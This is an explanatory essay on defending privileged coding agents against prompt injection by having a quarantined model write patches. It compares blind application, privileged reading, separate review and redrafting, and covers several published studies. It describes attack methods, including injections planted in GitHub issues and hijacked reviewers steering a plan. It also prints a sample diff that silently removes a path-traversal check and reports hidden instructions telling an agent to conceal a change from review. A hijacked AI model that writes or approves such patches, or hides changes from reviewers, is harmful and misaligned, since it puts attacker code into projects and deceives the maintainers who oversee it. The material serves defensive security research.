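# Patches written by a quarantined language model: can a privileged coding agent accept them safely?

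## Why a model without privileges is asked to write the patch

A coding agent is a program in which a large language model reads and edits source code, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step, with little human help. Software teams use such agents to work on bugs, which are often described in an *issue*, a written report on the project's page at a hosting service such as GitHub. On a public project, strangers can write issues too. The agent produces a *patch*, or diff, which is a file that lists the lines to add to and remove from the code base and sometimes includes a commit message and file settings.

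GitHub's Copilot cloud agent follows the usual route from issue to patch. When a developer assigns it an issue, the agent creates a separate branch of the code, opens a draft *pull request* (a proposal to merge the branch into the main version, with a page for reading and discussing the changes) and starts a session on GitHub's machines, as Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* describes. During the session, it can explore and change the code and run the project's tests, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. It adds its changes to the branch as it works and asks for a review at the end. A team can also set the agent to start automatically whenever somebody opens an issue. *Continuous integration* (CI) automatically builds and tests proposed changes, often on machines that hold credentials.

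### How a bug report can redirect the agent

*Prompt injection* is text in material a model reads that makes the model follow the instructions of the text's author instead of the user's. It works because the model receives the developer's request and a stranger's bug report as one text, and the report can contain requests too. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, measured the effect on a simple bug-fixing agent. The agent gets a bug report and a local copy of the repository, runs shell commands one at a time, and then generates its patch as a diff. The researchers took 180 real bug reports and added to each a request to create an unrelated file. The agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.2, included that file in its patch 98.9% of the time. The file was harmless, so a plainly destructive request might well succeed less often.

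In December 2025 the makers of Cline, a coding tool, set up an agent to sort incoming issues. Any GitHub user could trigger it by opening an issue, and it could run shell commands. It had no permission to change the code, but it shared storage with the job that built the nightly releases, which held the credentials for publishing them. In February 2026 an outsider used an exposed credential to publish an unauthorised version, which stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads. The added software was benign, but Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) concludes that letting a model with a shell read untrusted text in CI amounts to "giving every GitHub user shell access".

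Most defences work on the model itself. Providers train and prompt their models to distrust instructions found in outside material, and some systems add a separate classifier that flags suspicious text before the agent sees it, as *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes. These measures help. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports that only fairly long injections still work on the strongest recent models. But attackers who study a particular defence tend to find a way round it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that once an agent has read untrusted input, its designers must make it impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action, whether or not the model falls for it.

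### Privilege separation, from OpenSSH to language models

That way of thinking is older than language models. OpenSSH is a free program that lets people log in to remote computers. Its server interprets data sent by strangers over the network, but it also holds the highest privileges on the machine, which it needs to create terminals and use the server's secret key. A programming error in the code that interprets the data could give an attacker those privileges. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the server into two processes. An unprivileged child handles all the network traffic, under a user identity that owns nothing and with an empty directory as its file system. A privileged parent, the *monitor*, waits for requests from the child.

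The monitor accepts only a short list of requests, which changes with the stage of the login. It checks each request and shuts down if the child sends one that the current stage does not permit. The requests reveal little to the child. For example, the child needs a digital signature to prove the server's identity, so it can request one from the monitor, but no request returns the signing key.

Provos and colleagues assumed that an attacker could take complete control of the child, and asked what the attacker would gain. After the split, about two thirds of the source code, including outside libraries, ran without privileges. The split would have prevented several serious flaws already found in OpenSSH from giving an attacker control of the machine. It would have done the same for a flaw in a compression library, which no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have caught. Other programs, such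 as the mail system Postfix, had already used related designs. OpenSSH took the idea furthest, and its documentation now describes the separation as mandatory.

In April 2023 the programmer Simon Willison applied the scheme to AI assistants in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. His design divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program called the controller. The *privileged* model takes instructions from the user and can call tools, such as those for sending an email or deleting a file. It never reads anything a stranger could have written. The *quarantined* model reads that untrusted material but has no tools, and Willison expects it "to go rogue at any moment". The controller, which contains no language model, runs the tools, stores the results and controls what each model sees.

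Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model has the controller fetch the email, store it as VAR1, and get a summary of VAR1 from the quarantined model. The controller gives the quarantined model the real text, stores its answer as VAR2, and reports only that the summary exists. The privileged model then has the controller display VAR2 to the user. It directs the whole job without reading the email or the summary. Jacob and colleagues use the term *opaque variables* for values that the privileged side can pass along by name but never reads. Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model's task is to pick from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass the answer itself to the privileged model.

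The pattern protects the choice of actions but not their content. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal treatment, finds that an injection cannot add a tool call to the privileged model's plan. In one of its examples, however, the hijacked quarantined model copies notes into a reply, and the plan sends that reply as it would have sent a legitimate one. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes software harder to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection.

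### Where the pattern stalls

The email example works because the privileged model doesn't need to know what the email says, but fixing a bug requires knowing what the bug report says. Suppose a stranger files an issue reporting that a web application's file download fails when the filename contains spaces, and the maintainers want a coding agent to fix it.

Under the Dual LLM pattern, the privileged agent holds this report as an opaque variable. It has access to the fact that a report exists, but not to the fact that the problem is with downloads or involves spaces. If it asks the quarantined model to explain, the explanation is another opaque variable. Jacob and colleagues conclude that the agent is "forced to guess" at a plausible problem and its fix, which is hopeless in a repository of thousands of files. Making a complete plan before anyone reads the report does not help much either.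 As Hu and colleagues point out, a software engineering agent has to look at files, run commands, see them fail and revise its idea of the bug, and a plan made in advance cannot account for what the agent finds along the way.

So the quarantined side has to pass something about the bug to the privileged side. This is the *handoff*, and the choice of handoff largely determines what an attacker can still do.

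A quarantined model that has read an injection can reproduce it in its output, so Willison warned from the start against the obvious design, in which that model reads the issue and writes a free-text summary for the privileged agent. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested a two-agent system in which 63.7% of injections leaked into the first agent's summaries, even though those summaries had to follow a structured format. The format kept the second agent from acting on what leaked, but the paper acknowledges that the defence would weaken if attackers learned to phrase instructions that survive the formatting. Hu and colleagues allow free text but cap its length, assuming that a short hint has no room for a successful attack on a current model. That assumption is reasonable for now, but it is not the kind of guarantee that the OpenSSH monitor gives.

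A stricter handoff consists of a few typed fields, such as a file number, a line number and a bug category from a fixed list. These fields can't carry an instruction, but in the experiment by Jacob and colleagues, using them cut the share of bugs fixed from 68.3% to 45.0%, a loss they attribute to the role of natural language in real bug reports. For example, a line number can point to the download code, but there may be no field for the fact that spaces cause the failure.

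### The appeal of a finished patch

The remaining candidate is the patch itself. The quarantined model reads the issue in full, works in a disposable copy of the repository, tries out a fix and hands over only the diff. This stretches Willison's definition, because his quarantined model had no tools, and a model that fixes bugs needs a shell and a test suite. The model is still quarantined in the sense that it has no secrets and cannot change the real repository.

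A quarantined model that writes the patch directly produces what the designers want, so nobody has to fit the bug report into a schema and risk losing details needed for the fix. The privileged side doesn't need to understand the bug to direct the work, and in principle it can treat the patch as an opaque variable and let an ordinary program apply it. A person or program can also review the patch before it takes effect, because a diff lists every line it would change, whereas an agent with a shell can leave effects scattered across a machine.

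Software teams already have a routine for handling patches from strangers. Open-source projects receive them as pull requests, then review and test them. Companies that sell coding agents have fitted their products into this routine. GitHub requires a human to review and merge what Copilot cloud agent proposes, and by default holds back the automated CI jobs until someone with write access approves them. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a separate system for running agents inside CI that is even closer to the quarantined design. Its agent holds no secrets and cannot write to the repository directly. It can only queue changes, such as a proposed pull request, and after it exits, only the changes that pass a series of fixed checks go through.

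The comparison with OpenSSH is weaker in one respect, because a patch is far less constrained than a request to OpenSSH's monitor. Provos and colleagues kept the interface between the child process and the monitor narrow because they expected a compromised child to attack through it. The monitor could tell whether a request was permitted by looking it up in a table. A patch can contain any program text, and the project will later run that text, possibly with far more privilege than the quarantined model ever had. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a hijacked coding agent that cannot send a dangerous web request can write the request into the code for someone else to run. Quarantine keeps the attacker's instructions away from the privileged agent, but it does not by itself keep the attacker's code out of the repository.

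### What the attacker controls

The threat model has two parts. The attacker writes the issue, and the quarantined model is fully under the attacker's direction.

The attacker is therefore a stranger with an account. On an open-source project, the attacker can also study the code, tests and contribution rules at leisure. The attacker has no write access or project credentials, and cannot change the instructions that the maintainers gave to the privileged agent or to any program that handles the patch. The attacker can affect the project only through the quarantined model's output.

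The assumption about the quarantined model is deliberately pessimistic because no one can predict which malicious issue will succeed, and the attacker can keep trying. Most models will probably still write an honest fix for most such issues, at least some of the time. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a blog post named after the paper it discusses, Willison (2025) recommends treating anyone who gets text into a prompt as having "complete control over what happens next". Provos and colleagues made the same assumption about their child process, and GitHub designs its CI system assuming that the agent will try to read and write things it should not.

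For security purposes, the patch's author is whoever wrote the issue, so the reputation of the company that trained the model is no reason to trust the patch. The model's explanation of the change and its report that all the tests passed deserve no more trust than the change itself. An attack also doesn't need to contain an instruction, because a persuasive bug report that asks for the wrong fix can do the same damage as an injection. A threat model for patches should therefore include attacks that merely mislead a model with false information, which Jacob and colleagues leave out of theirs. A *hostile patch* is one whose content an attacker has influenced, by either method, in order to do harm. It may also fix the reported bug, for example by making the download work for names with spaces.

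## Who drafts, who reads and who applies

There are four main designs for deciding whether a quarantined model's patch goes into the repository. In *blind application*, an *applier* (an ordinary program with write access and no language model) installs the patch, and no privileged model reads it. In *privileged reading*, the privileged agent reads the patch and then applies or edits it. In *separate review*, another language model without tools reads the patch and returns only a verdict. In *redrafting*, the privileged side writes its own patch and uses the quarantined model's draft only to help choose among its own plans.

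These designs differ in what text reaches the privileged agent and in how untrusted code comes to count as trusted. Computer security has established terms for that change from untrusted to trusted.

### Integrity labels and endorsement

An *integrity label* records whether an untrusted source could have influenced a piece of data. The simplest scheme has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, and anything derived from both is labelled U. Suppose the quarantined model reads the maintainers' instructions (T), the repository (T) and a stranger's report that downloads fail when a filename contains spaces (U). Its patch is labelled U whether it is honest or hostile, because the label records only possible influence.

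Two agent systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, combine such labels with the Dual LLM pattern. In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any untrusted data. The program can call tools and quarantined models, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain. An interpreter runs the program, and *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* stresses that the interpreter, not the model, tags each value. A hijacked model therefore cannot mark its own output as trusted.

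FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), is more flexible because its privileged model chooses each step as it goes. When a tool returns data that would lower the integrity of the conversation, FIDES stores the data in an opaque variable. The model can read the contents, but doing so makes the whole conversation U. Before each tool call, an ordinary program compares the labels with a policy. The strict policy for a consequential action requires T for both the decision to act and every argument. A looser policy checks only some of the arguments. For example, it may let an agent send a message whose text came from a web search, as long as the decision to send it and the recipient are T.

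Under the strict policy, nobody could apply a patch drafted from a stranger's issue, because the patch is U from the start. Applying it requires *endorsement*, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes as a controlled exception under which a system treats selected untrusted data as trusted "for a defined purpose". The purpose matters because a team may be willing to run a patch on a disposable test machine long before it would ship the patch to users. The endorser can be a person, a program, a model or a rule written in advance. Endorsement changes the patch's label but not the patch, so the label is only as reliable as the endorser.

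Endorsing data is different from approving an action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email with ten tasks for an agent. If the user endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten without asking again. If the agent reads the email without this endorsement, its context becomes U (untrusted) and the user has to approve each of the ten actions.

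The difference has lasting effects in a repository. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) presents a command shell for agents that stores labels with the files. The shell holds a command's changes in a separate layer, checks them against a policy and asks the user about any that break it. If the user approves, the shell writes the changes, but the files keep the label U. Each file has a single label, so a two-line fix makes the whole download module untrusted, and any later command that reads the module inherits the label. A project that fixes many bugs reported by strangers this way would eventually have a mostly untrusted code base. At some point its maintainers would have to endorse the patches as well as approve the writes.

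Labels also protect only what the policy covers. In one test, Flowsh stopped all 40 attacks that tried to overwrite protected files or leak private data. The attacker fully controlled the model's output, and no human was available to approve anything. But the same policy let untrusted commands write inside the task's own directory, where a coding agent would normally keep the source code, so a hostile change to the download module would have broken no rule.

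Each of the four designs amounts to a different choice of endorser:

| Design | What the privileged agent reads | What the attacker can influence | What endorses the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind application | At most, that a patch exists | Every line of the patch | The rule that lets the applier install it |
| Privileged reading | The whole patch | Every line, and the agent's later actions | The privileged agent |
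| Separate review | A verdict | Every line, and the verdict | The reviewer |
| Redrafting | Numbers and choices from fixed lists | Where the agent looks and which plan it follows | Nothing, because the system discards the draft |

### Blind application

In this design, the privileged agent holds the patch as an opaque variable and has the applier install it. A fixed script can do this instead, and the system then needs no privileged model. Because the agent never reads the patch, the patch cannot redirect it, a property that *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls control-flow integrity. As in the email example, however, this does not protect the content of the patch.

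That gap is tolerable when the data is the text of a message, but much more serious when the data is a program. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of information flow in agents, criticises FIDES's confidentiality guarantee for ignoring control flow that depends on data, and adds that such a guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable. The criticism concerns leaks, but a patch raises the same difficulty for integrity, because it is data while the applier handles it and becomes control when the project runs it.

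The published success rates are therefore weak evidence about this design. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and counted no successful injections when its policies were enforced. They left out attacks that changed some text without redirecting the agent or leaking anything, which was reasonable for a study of agents' actions. But a hostile patch that the agent applies without reading can change code in the same way, without redirecting the agent or leaking anything.

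If the applier installs whatever it receives, the person who wrote that rule has endorsed every future patch without seeing any of them. Fixed checks before the applier, as in GitHub's system for agents in CI, can narrow that endorsement. With or without these checks, the guarantee about the agent's actions holds as long as nothing from the patch leaks back to the agent. A yes-or-no answer on whether the patch applied cleanly doesn't threaten this guarantee, but a full error log might, because it can repeat text from the patch. The agent also loses its protection the next time it opens one of the changed files, unless the system still labels that file untrusted and hides its contents.

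### Privileged reading

The privileged agent may know the project's conventions, and if it reads the patch it can tidy up a clumsy fix or refuse one that looks wrong. Reading the patch also exposes the agent to any instructions in the comments, error messages, documentation or commit message, while it has access to its tools and credentials. An attacker needs only one more step than against an undefended agent, which is to get the quarantined model to copy the instructions into its patch.

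Hu and colleagues measured how hard such copying is. They added text to bug reports telling the quarantined agent to pass on a prepared message as its short hint to the privileged one, and the quarantined agent did so every time. They also varied the maximum hint length from 50 to 200 characters, which is still shorter than most patches, and found that longer hints made the privileged agent easier to attack.

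Under FIDES's rules, an agent that reads the patch has an untrusted context, so the strict policy would stop it from applying that patch or taking any other consequential action. The design is usable only if the system accepts the agent's own judgement as the endorsement, but the patch may already have hijacked the agent by then. Security therefore depends on how well the model resists injections, and the architecture guarantees nothing here.

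Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a similar problem in their case study of a software engineering agent that reads online documentation, installs packages and pushes commits. They worry that third-party code or documentation could hijack the agent, and they compare three designs.

The simplest design is an ordinary agent that asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, such as downloading a package or pushing a commit. Kim and colleagues consider this a burden on the user and easy to bypass. A hijacked agent can, for example, add a line that imports a malicious package and wait for the user to install it when the build fails. They also cite a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the requests pile up.

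Designers could also restrict the agent to trusted documentation and code whenever it performs sensitive actions. This is somewhat safer but makes the agent much less useful, and the security depends on which sources and tools they select.

In the design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the safest, a quarantined model reads the outside code or documentation and converts it into a formal description of its interface, which lists the functions a program can call. The privileged agent sees only this description. The format is strict and, for instance, limits method names to 30 characters. They prefer the description to the code itself because an injection would have to survive the conversion, which they think unlikely if the format is strict enough. But the conversion also removes all explanations and examples that the privileged agent could have used.

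An interface description is useful to an agent that wants to call somebody else's library. It is much less useful for judging a bug fix, because many fixes don't change the interface. The function that sends a file to the user would probably have the same name and arguments before and after the repair, and a hostile repair could keep them too. The description keeps instructions out of the agent's context, but it doesn't show that the library behaves well when the agent's program calls it, so somebody still has to decide whether to trust the code.

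### Separate review

A separate reviewer can read the full patch without putting the privileged agent at risk. The reviewer has no tools and can return only "accept" or "reject", so the worst it can do if hijacked is give the wrong answer.

FIDES formalises this idea by ranking types of output according to how much information they can carry. A Boolean (a yes-or-no value) is at the bottom, a choice from a fixed list is above it and free text is at the top. A policy may then accept an untrusted Boolean where it would refuse an untrusted string. Costa and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has to add a meeting to the calendar if somebody has requested one by email. A quarantined model reads the emails and answers yes or no, and the assistant uses only that answer to decide what to do next. They relax the policy here because a Boolean on its own is unlikely to deliver a prompt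 injection.

The argument is sound for the agent that reads the bit, but it doesn't limit what the bit can trigger. In the calendar example, a wrong answer produces an unwanted appointment or a missed one. When the bit means "apply this patch", a wrong answer installs code the attacker chose, even if the attacker has no other influence over the agent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* uses the term *branch steering* for attacks that make a fixed plan take a valid but harmful branch. A plan with the step "if the reviewer accepts, apply the patch" has such a branch.

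Labels that track only the arguments of a call can miss this attack, because the decision to apply the patch depends on the verdict, which is not an argument. The system could then record the decision as trusted even though the attacker made it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that labels which follow data but not control flow do not protect every plan, and its counterexample is a plan that branches.

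*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden text on GitHub, recommends that a patch never pass a security gate on a model's verdict alone, because that verdict is text an attacker can influence. The model can still serve as a veto if its rejection stops the patch and its acceptance only sends the patch on to the next check. A hijacked reviewer can then fail to stop a hostile patch, but it cannot let through one that another check would have caught.

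### The missing specification

A reviewer also needs to know what the patch is for. That information is in the issue, so the reviewer must either read the attacker's text in full or judge the repair without knowing what was broken.

Suppose the patch for the download bug relaxes the rule for which filenames the application accepts. A reviewer with access to the repository can see that the rule protects the file system, and can look for signs of harm such as a removed check or a new network connection. But the fix may require relaxing the rule somewhat. Without knowing that spaces in filenames cause the bug, the reviewer cannot tell whether the patch relaxes the rule by the right amount or whether the change was needed at all.

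*AACR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automatic code review, includes a case in which the reviewing model received irrelevant background material along with the diff. According to the paper, such a reviewer reliably catches only problems visible in the diff itself, such as spelling mistakes and style violations. The paper recommends agents that look up context as they need it. That would help a reviewer understand the download code, but the repository may contain no record of a complaint that arrived this morning.

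In one comparison by Hu and colleagues, the privileged agent had to fix bugs using the repository but no information from the issue reports. It solved none of the tasks, while an agent that could read the reports solved 61.2%. Reviewing a fix is easier than inventing one because the patch gives some clue to its purpose, but that clue comes from the attacker.

A reviewer who sees the issue report can check that the patch makes the requested change, but the report may be false. A stranger can describe a sensible security check as a bug, with a convincing example of the inconvenience it causes, and a patch that removes the check would match the report. To find out whether the change was needed, a reviewer must compare the report with something the stranger did not write, such as the project's documentation, its existing tests or a maintainer's account of how the software should behave. A maintainer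 can give the reviewer a specification by writing one trusted sentence about the bug, but this requires some of the human work that the agent was meant to save.

### Redrafting

Jacob and colleagues' method, *type-directed privilege separation*, lets a model read the issue and judge possible repairs against it. The model can pass only whole numbers, decimal numbers, Booleans and items from a list vetted by the designers to the privileged side, so it cannot pass free text. Arrays have a small maximum length so that nobody can spell out a message in a long run of numbers.

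For bug fixing, the quarantined agent gets the full report and explores a copy of the repository, as an ordinary coding agent would. Its handoff has three parts:

- `bug_category` is one of about fifty types of bug, such as a race condition, improper parsing or a missing return value.
- `fix_scope` is the expected difficulty: a small local fix, a fix in several places or a complex one.
- `code_regions` is a list of places in the code. Each entry has a file number, a first and last line, and a role from a list of eight, such as "suspected to contain the bug" or "test region that likely covers the buggy behavior".

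The file numbers refer to a sorted list of the repository's files that the system makes before the run. The system later replaces each number with the matching path, so the quarantined agent never writes a filename.

A planner then receives the handoff and a clean copy of the repository. It explores the code and writes three possible repair plans in ordinary English. Free text is acceptable here because the planner has read nothing the attacker wrote.

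Next, another quarantined model acts as judge. It sees the bug report, the last steps of the quarantined agent's reasoning and that agent's attempted fix. It compares the plans in pairs, keeps the better one each time and returns only the winner's number. Finally, the privileged agent starts from another clean copy and writes the patch using the handoff and the winning plan. The system never applies the quarantined agent's attempted fix.

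In the download example, the handoff might point to the function that reads filenames and give the category "improper parsing", but it has no field for mentioning spaces. The judge has read the report, so if one of the three plans deals with spaces, the judge can recognise it as the right one. This restores only a little of the missing specification, because a choice among three plans carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. If none of the plans deals with spaces, the judge cannot request one that does.

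The rest of the handoff has room for a short message. In a repository of 2,000 files with up to 1,000 lines each, a list of ten regions could hold roughly 350 bits, about as much as fifty characters of plain text. The defence therefore depends on how the privileged agent reads the handoff, not on the handoff being tiny. The agent must treat each line number only as a line number, and not as a code for something else.

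Jacob and colleagues tested the design on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks built from GitHub issues in Python projects such as Django and scikit-learn. Each task has tests that check whether a patch fixes the problem. The researchers removed the feature requests, set aside 52 tasks for developing the system and dropped three that crashed, which left 180. All the agents ran on GPT-5.2.

| Agent | Tasks solved, no attack | Injections that succeeded |
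|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Redrafting | 45.0% | 0.0% |

The defended agent made 42 fewer successful repairs than the undefended agent's 123, a drop of about a third. Jacob and colleagues point out that its 45.0% success rate is close to what an undefended Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored on the full benchmark. That score is modest by the standards of late 2026, although better models should help the defended agent too.

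### Is the final patch "guaranteed to be safe"?

According to Jacob and colleagues, the privileged agent's inputs are free of prompt injection, and the patch it generates is therefore "guaranteed to be safe". The claim about the inputs is well founded, provided the clean copy is trustworthy. No sentence from the issue reaches the planner or the privileged agent, so the attacker cannot dictate code to them. The other three designs lack this protection. In blind application and separate review, the quarantined model writes the code that reaches the repository, and in privileged reading it may do so.

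The experiment supports something weaker than the second half of the claim. An attack counted as successful only if the patch contained the unrelated file that the injection requested. The 0% success rate confirms that the request did not get through, as expected, since the handoff has no field that could hold it. It does not measure whether an attacker can make the patch weaken the program. Even with no attacker, the defended agent failed to fix the bug in 55% of the tasks, so calling its patches "safe" cannot mean they are correct.

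The threat model also leaves out deception. Jacob and colleagues list as a limitation that an attacker could get the quarantined agent to send irrelevant details to the privileged one. They describe this mainly as a threat to the agent's usefulness, but it can also threaten security. A false report, or a hijacked quarantined agent, could mark a working security check as the region to change and label it "incorrect conditional logic". Every field would be valid. The planner might then propose three ways of altering the check, and a hijacked judge could pick the most damaging, so branch steering could again lead to harmful code, this time written by an honest model.

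Such an attack is harder than putting finished code into a patch, because the planner reads the real repository and may find that the check is correct, and the attacker cannot be sure that any plan will do the damage. Jacob and colleagues did not test how often it would work. Their design guarantees that the attacker's words do not reach the model that writes the patch. The patch's safety also depends on the handoff being true, which the handoff's types cannot ensure. The system endorses the handoff because of its form, and then labels the privileged agent's patch as trusted although no one has checked what the patch does.

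The guarantee also assumes that the clean copy of the repository is free of hostile text. If an earlier hostile patch left instructions in a comment, the planner and the privileged agent could both read them. A project that redrafts some patches and applies others blind would need to label its files to avoid this.

### Buying back the lost repairs

A few words from the report would presumably have helped with most of the bugs that redrafting fails to fix. Twin Agent, the hint system by Hu and colleagues, allows those words through. At each step, its quarantined agent looks at what the privileged agent has done so far and may send a hint of up to 100 characters, but the privileged agent still writes the patch itself. The privileged agent gets a warning not to treat hints as commands, and a detector blocks hints that look like injections.

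On 232 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, again with GPT-5.2, Twin Agent solved 62.5%, slightly more than the undefended agent. None of the ordinary injections succeeded, and the system cost about twice as much to run. The two studies used different selections of tasks, but each included an undefended agent for comparison. Relative to that baseline, the solve rate fell by 23 percentage points with typed fields and did not fall with Twin Agent's short hints.

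This design gives up the security guarantee. Hu and colleagues also built a stronger attack. One model refined a malicious hint over up to 100 rounds, and the bug report then got the quarantined agent to pass it on. Malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of the 232 tasks, and in 11 of them (4.7% of the total) the privileged agent eventually carried out the attacker's command, which was to write a secret code to a file or delete a file. When the researchers ran those 11 tasks five more times each, the attack never worked, so they attribute the successes to chance. Even chance successes matter on a public project, where an attacker can keep filing issues. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of fifteen would more likely than not succeed.

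## What a patch carries besides the fix

The web application in the running example keeps its downloadable files in one folder. Web addresses cannot contain spaces, so a browser that wants `annual report.pdf` asks for `annual%20report.pdf`. The application then looks for a file with `%20` in its name and finds nothing. This patch makes the download work:

```diff
Subject: Fix downloads of files with spaces in their names

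diff --git a/app/downloads.py b/app/downloads.py
index 5d1e0c7..a94b2f3 100644
--- a/app/downloads.py
+++ b/app/downloads.py
@@ -8,7 +8,6 @@
 ROOT = Path("/srv/files")
 
 def download_path(raw_name):
-    path = (ROOT / raw_name).resolve()
-    if not path.is_relative_to(ROOT):
-        raise ValueError("outside the download folder")
+    # Browsers send a space as %20, so restore it first.
+    path = ROOT / raw_name.replace("%20", " ")
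     return path
```

The patch removes the lines that begin with a minus sign and adds the lines that begin with a plus sign. `ROOT` is the download folder. The old code worked out the full path of the requested file and raised an error if the path lay outside `ROOT`. The new code turns `%20` back into a space but drops the check. Anyone who requests a name that leads up into a parent folder can now download any file the application can read, including its passwords if it keeps them in a file. Programmers call this weakness *path traversal*. Fixing the bug required changing only the first of the three removed lines.

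The patch contains no message to a language model, and its subject line and comment are both true. An attacker could get the quarantined model to write it by hijacking the model, or perhaps just by complaining in the bug report that the check gets in the way.

At least one person has tried to get a coding agent to write a hostile patch by filing an issue. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* describes a small Discord game whose owner has a coding agent implement players' feature requests, which arrive as GitHub issues. In September 2026, a request for a new command included instructions, in text that GitHub does not display, to make the command award the requester a million points and to keep that part secret during review.

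### The parts of a patch

The lines starting with `---` and `+++` give the path of the file to change. Whoever controls the patch chooses these paths, and can add files that have nothing to do with downloads. A change to a build script can do more harm than a change to a help page, because a build machine runs the script. A path can also lead outside the intended folder, either directly or through a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location). *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) lists both tricks among the threats to coding agents that unpack archives.

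The number `100644` is the *file mode*. Git, which most projects use to track changes, marks an ordinary file with `100644`, a file that can run as a program with `100755`, and a symbolic link with `120000`. A patch can change a file's mode without changing its text, so a reviewer who looks only at the added and removed lines may miss the change.

The *commit message* offers people and models an explanation of the change and stays in the project's history. It does not affect the finished program, but certain phrases in it can trigger actions on hosting services. On GitHub, for example, they can close an issue or skip some automated tests.

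Python ignores comments, including the one about browsers, so a comment can hold any text of any length. But the program may display a *string* (text in quotation marks), send it to a database or even run it as code. Removing a string can matter too. The error message "outside the download folder" was the only explanation of the check in this file, so without it, a programmer who reads the function later will have less reason to suspect that something is missing.

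*Identifiers* are the names programmers give to functions and variables, such as `raw_name`. If the patch renamed this variable `checked_name` throughout, Python would run the function the same way, but a reader might assume that other code had already checked its value.

The example patch has no *tests*. An honest author would probably add one that downloads a file with a space in its name. A hostile author could add the same test and delete an existing one that requests a file outside the folder. Tests are also code that the CI machine runs.

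*Dependencies* are outside libraries that a project uses, usually listed in a configuration file. One line added to that file can bring in thousands of lines of code that the diff does not show. In NYU's *GlassWorm Malware Hides in Invisible Open-Source Code*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos describes how a single poisoned component can spread malware through chains of dependencies.

The rest of the patch is its *logic*, the instructions that the computer carries out. The logic in this patch is four lines of code, three removed and one added, and these changes cause all the damage.

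### Compilers and language models read different things

Researchers have long treated source code as having two channels. *Deep Learning to Detect Redundant Method Comments* (2018) calls software "bimodal", with an algorithmic channel for devices and a natural-language channel of comments and identifiers for developers. *NatGen* (2022) also distinguishes a formal channel from a natural one, and points out that a programmer can rewrite the syntax heavily without changing what the program does.

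Compilers and runtimes act on the formal channel, which is the patch's logic and configuration. They ignore comments, with a few exceptions such as comments that set compiler options. A language model receives both channels as text, so it may follow an instruction written in a comment.

A patch can therefore be harmless to one recipient and harmful to the other. A patch that only adds a comment leaves the compiled program unchanged, but the comment may redirect an agent that reads it. A privileged agent could read the example patch without any risk of being redirected, but the patch becomes dangerous when Python runs the new function.

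People used to be the main readers of the natural channel. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should review routine changes and leave only high-risk ones to humans. If projects follow that advice, a language model will be the only reader of most comments before they enter the code base.

A model that writes code can also implement insecure logic described in a comment. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) gave ten models 700 unfinished pieces of a Python web application, each with a comment describing an insecure way to complete the code. The comments covered ten weaknesses, including path traversal. Depending on the model, 77.4% to 92.3% of the completions contained a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% for ordinary coding tasks.

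These numbers probably overstate the danger of a stray comment. The prompt told the models to complete the parts that the comments marked, so a model that followed a comment was also doing what the user asked. The ordinary tasks were different tasks rather than secure versions of the same ones, and all the models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters. Still, the experiment shows that a comment, which compilers ignore, can lead a model to write a working vulnerability.

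### How much fits into a patch

The *capacity* of a handoff is the number of bits an attacker could send through it. A field with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits. In the redrafting system by Jacob and colleagues, one code region consists of a role from a list of eight, a file number and two line numbers. For a repository of 1,000 files, with line numbers below 1,000, its capacity is about

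log₂ 8 + 3 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 3 + 29.9 ≈ 33 bits.

Each byte of a patch can carry up to 8 bits, so a 2-kilobyte patch can carry up to 16,000 bits, nearly 500 times as much as the code region. The actual limit is somewhat lower because a patch has to follow a format, but comments and strings leave most of the space free.

| Handoff | Capacity in bits, at most |
|---|---|
| A reviewer's verdict | 1 |
| A choice among three plans | 1.6 |
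| One typed code region | 33 |
| A hint of 100 plain characters | 800 |
| The example patch (about 520 bytes) | 4,200 |
| A patch of 2 kilobytes | 16,000 |

A patch has plenty of room for instructions. The injection that Jacob and colleagues used against their bug-fixing agent was 167 characters long, or about 1,340 bits. A 2-kilobyte patch could hold the download fix and eight messages of that length in plain English. One such message would fill about forty code regions.

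However, capacity is a poor measure of harm. A handoff that could only name a file and a range of lines to delete would need about 30 bits, less than one code region, and that is enough to remove the folder check. A false "accept" from a reviewer takes only one bit. The size of a patch can also be deceptive, because a twenty-character dependency line may bring in megabytes of code.

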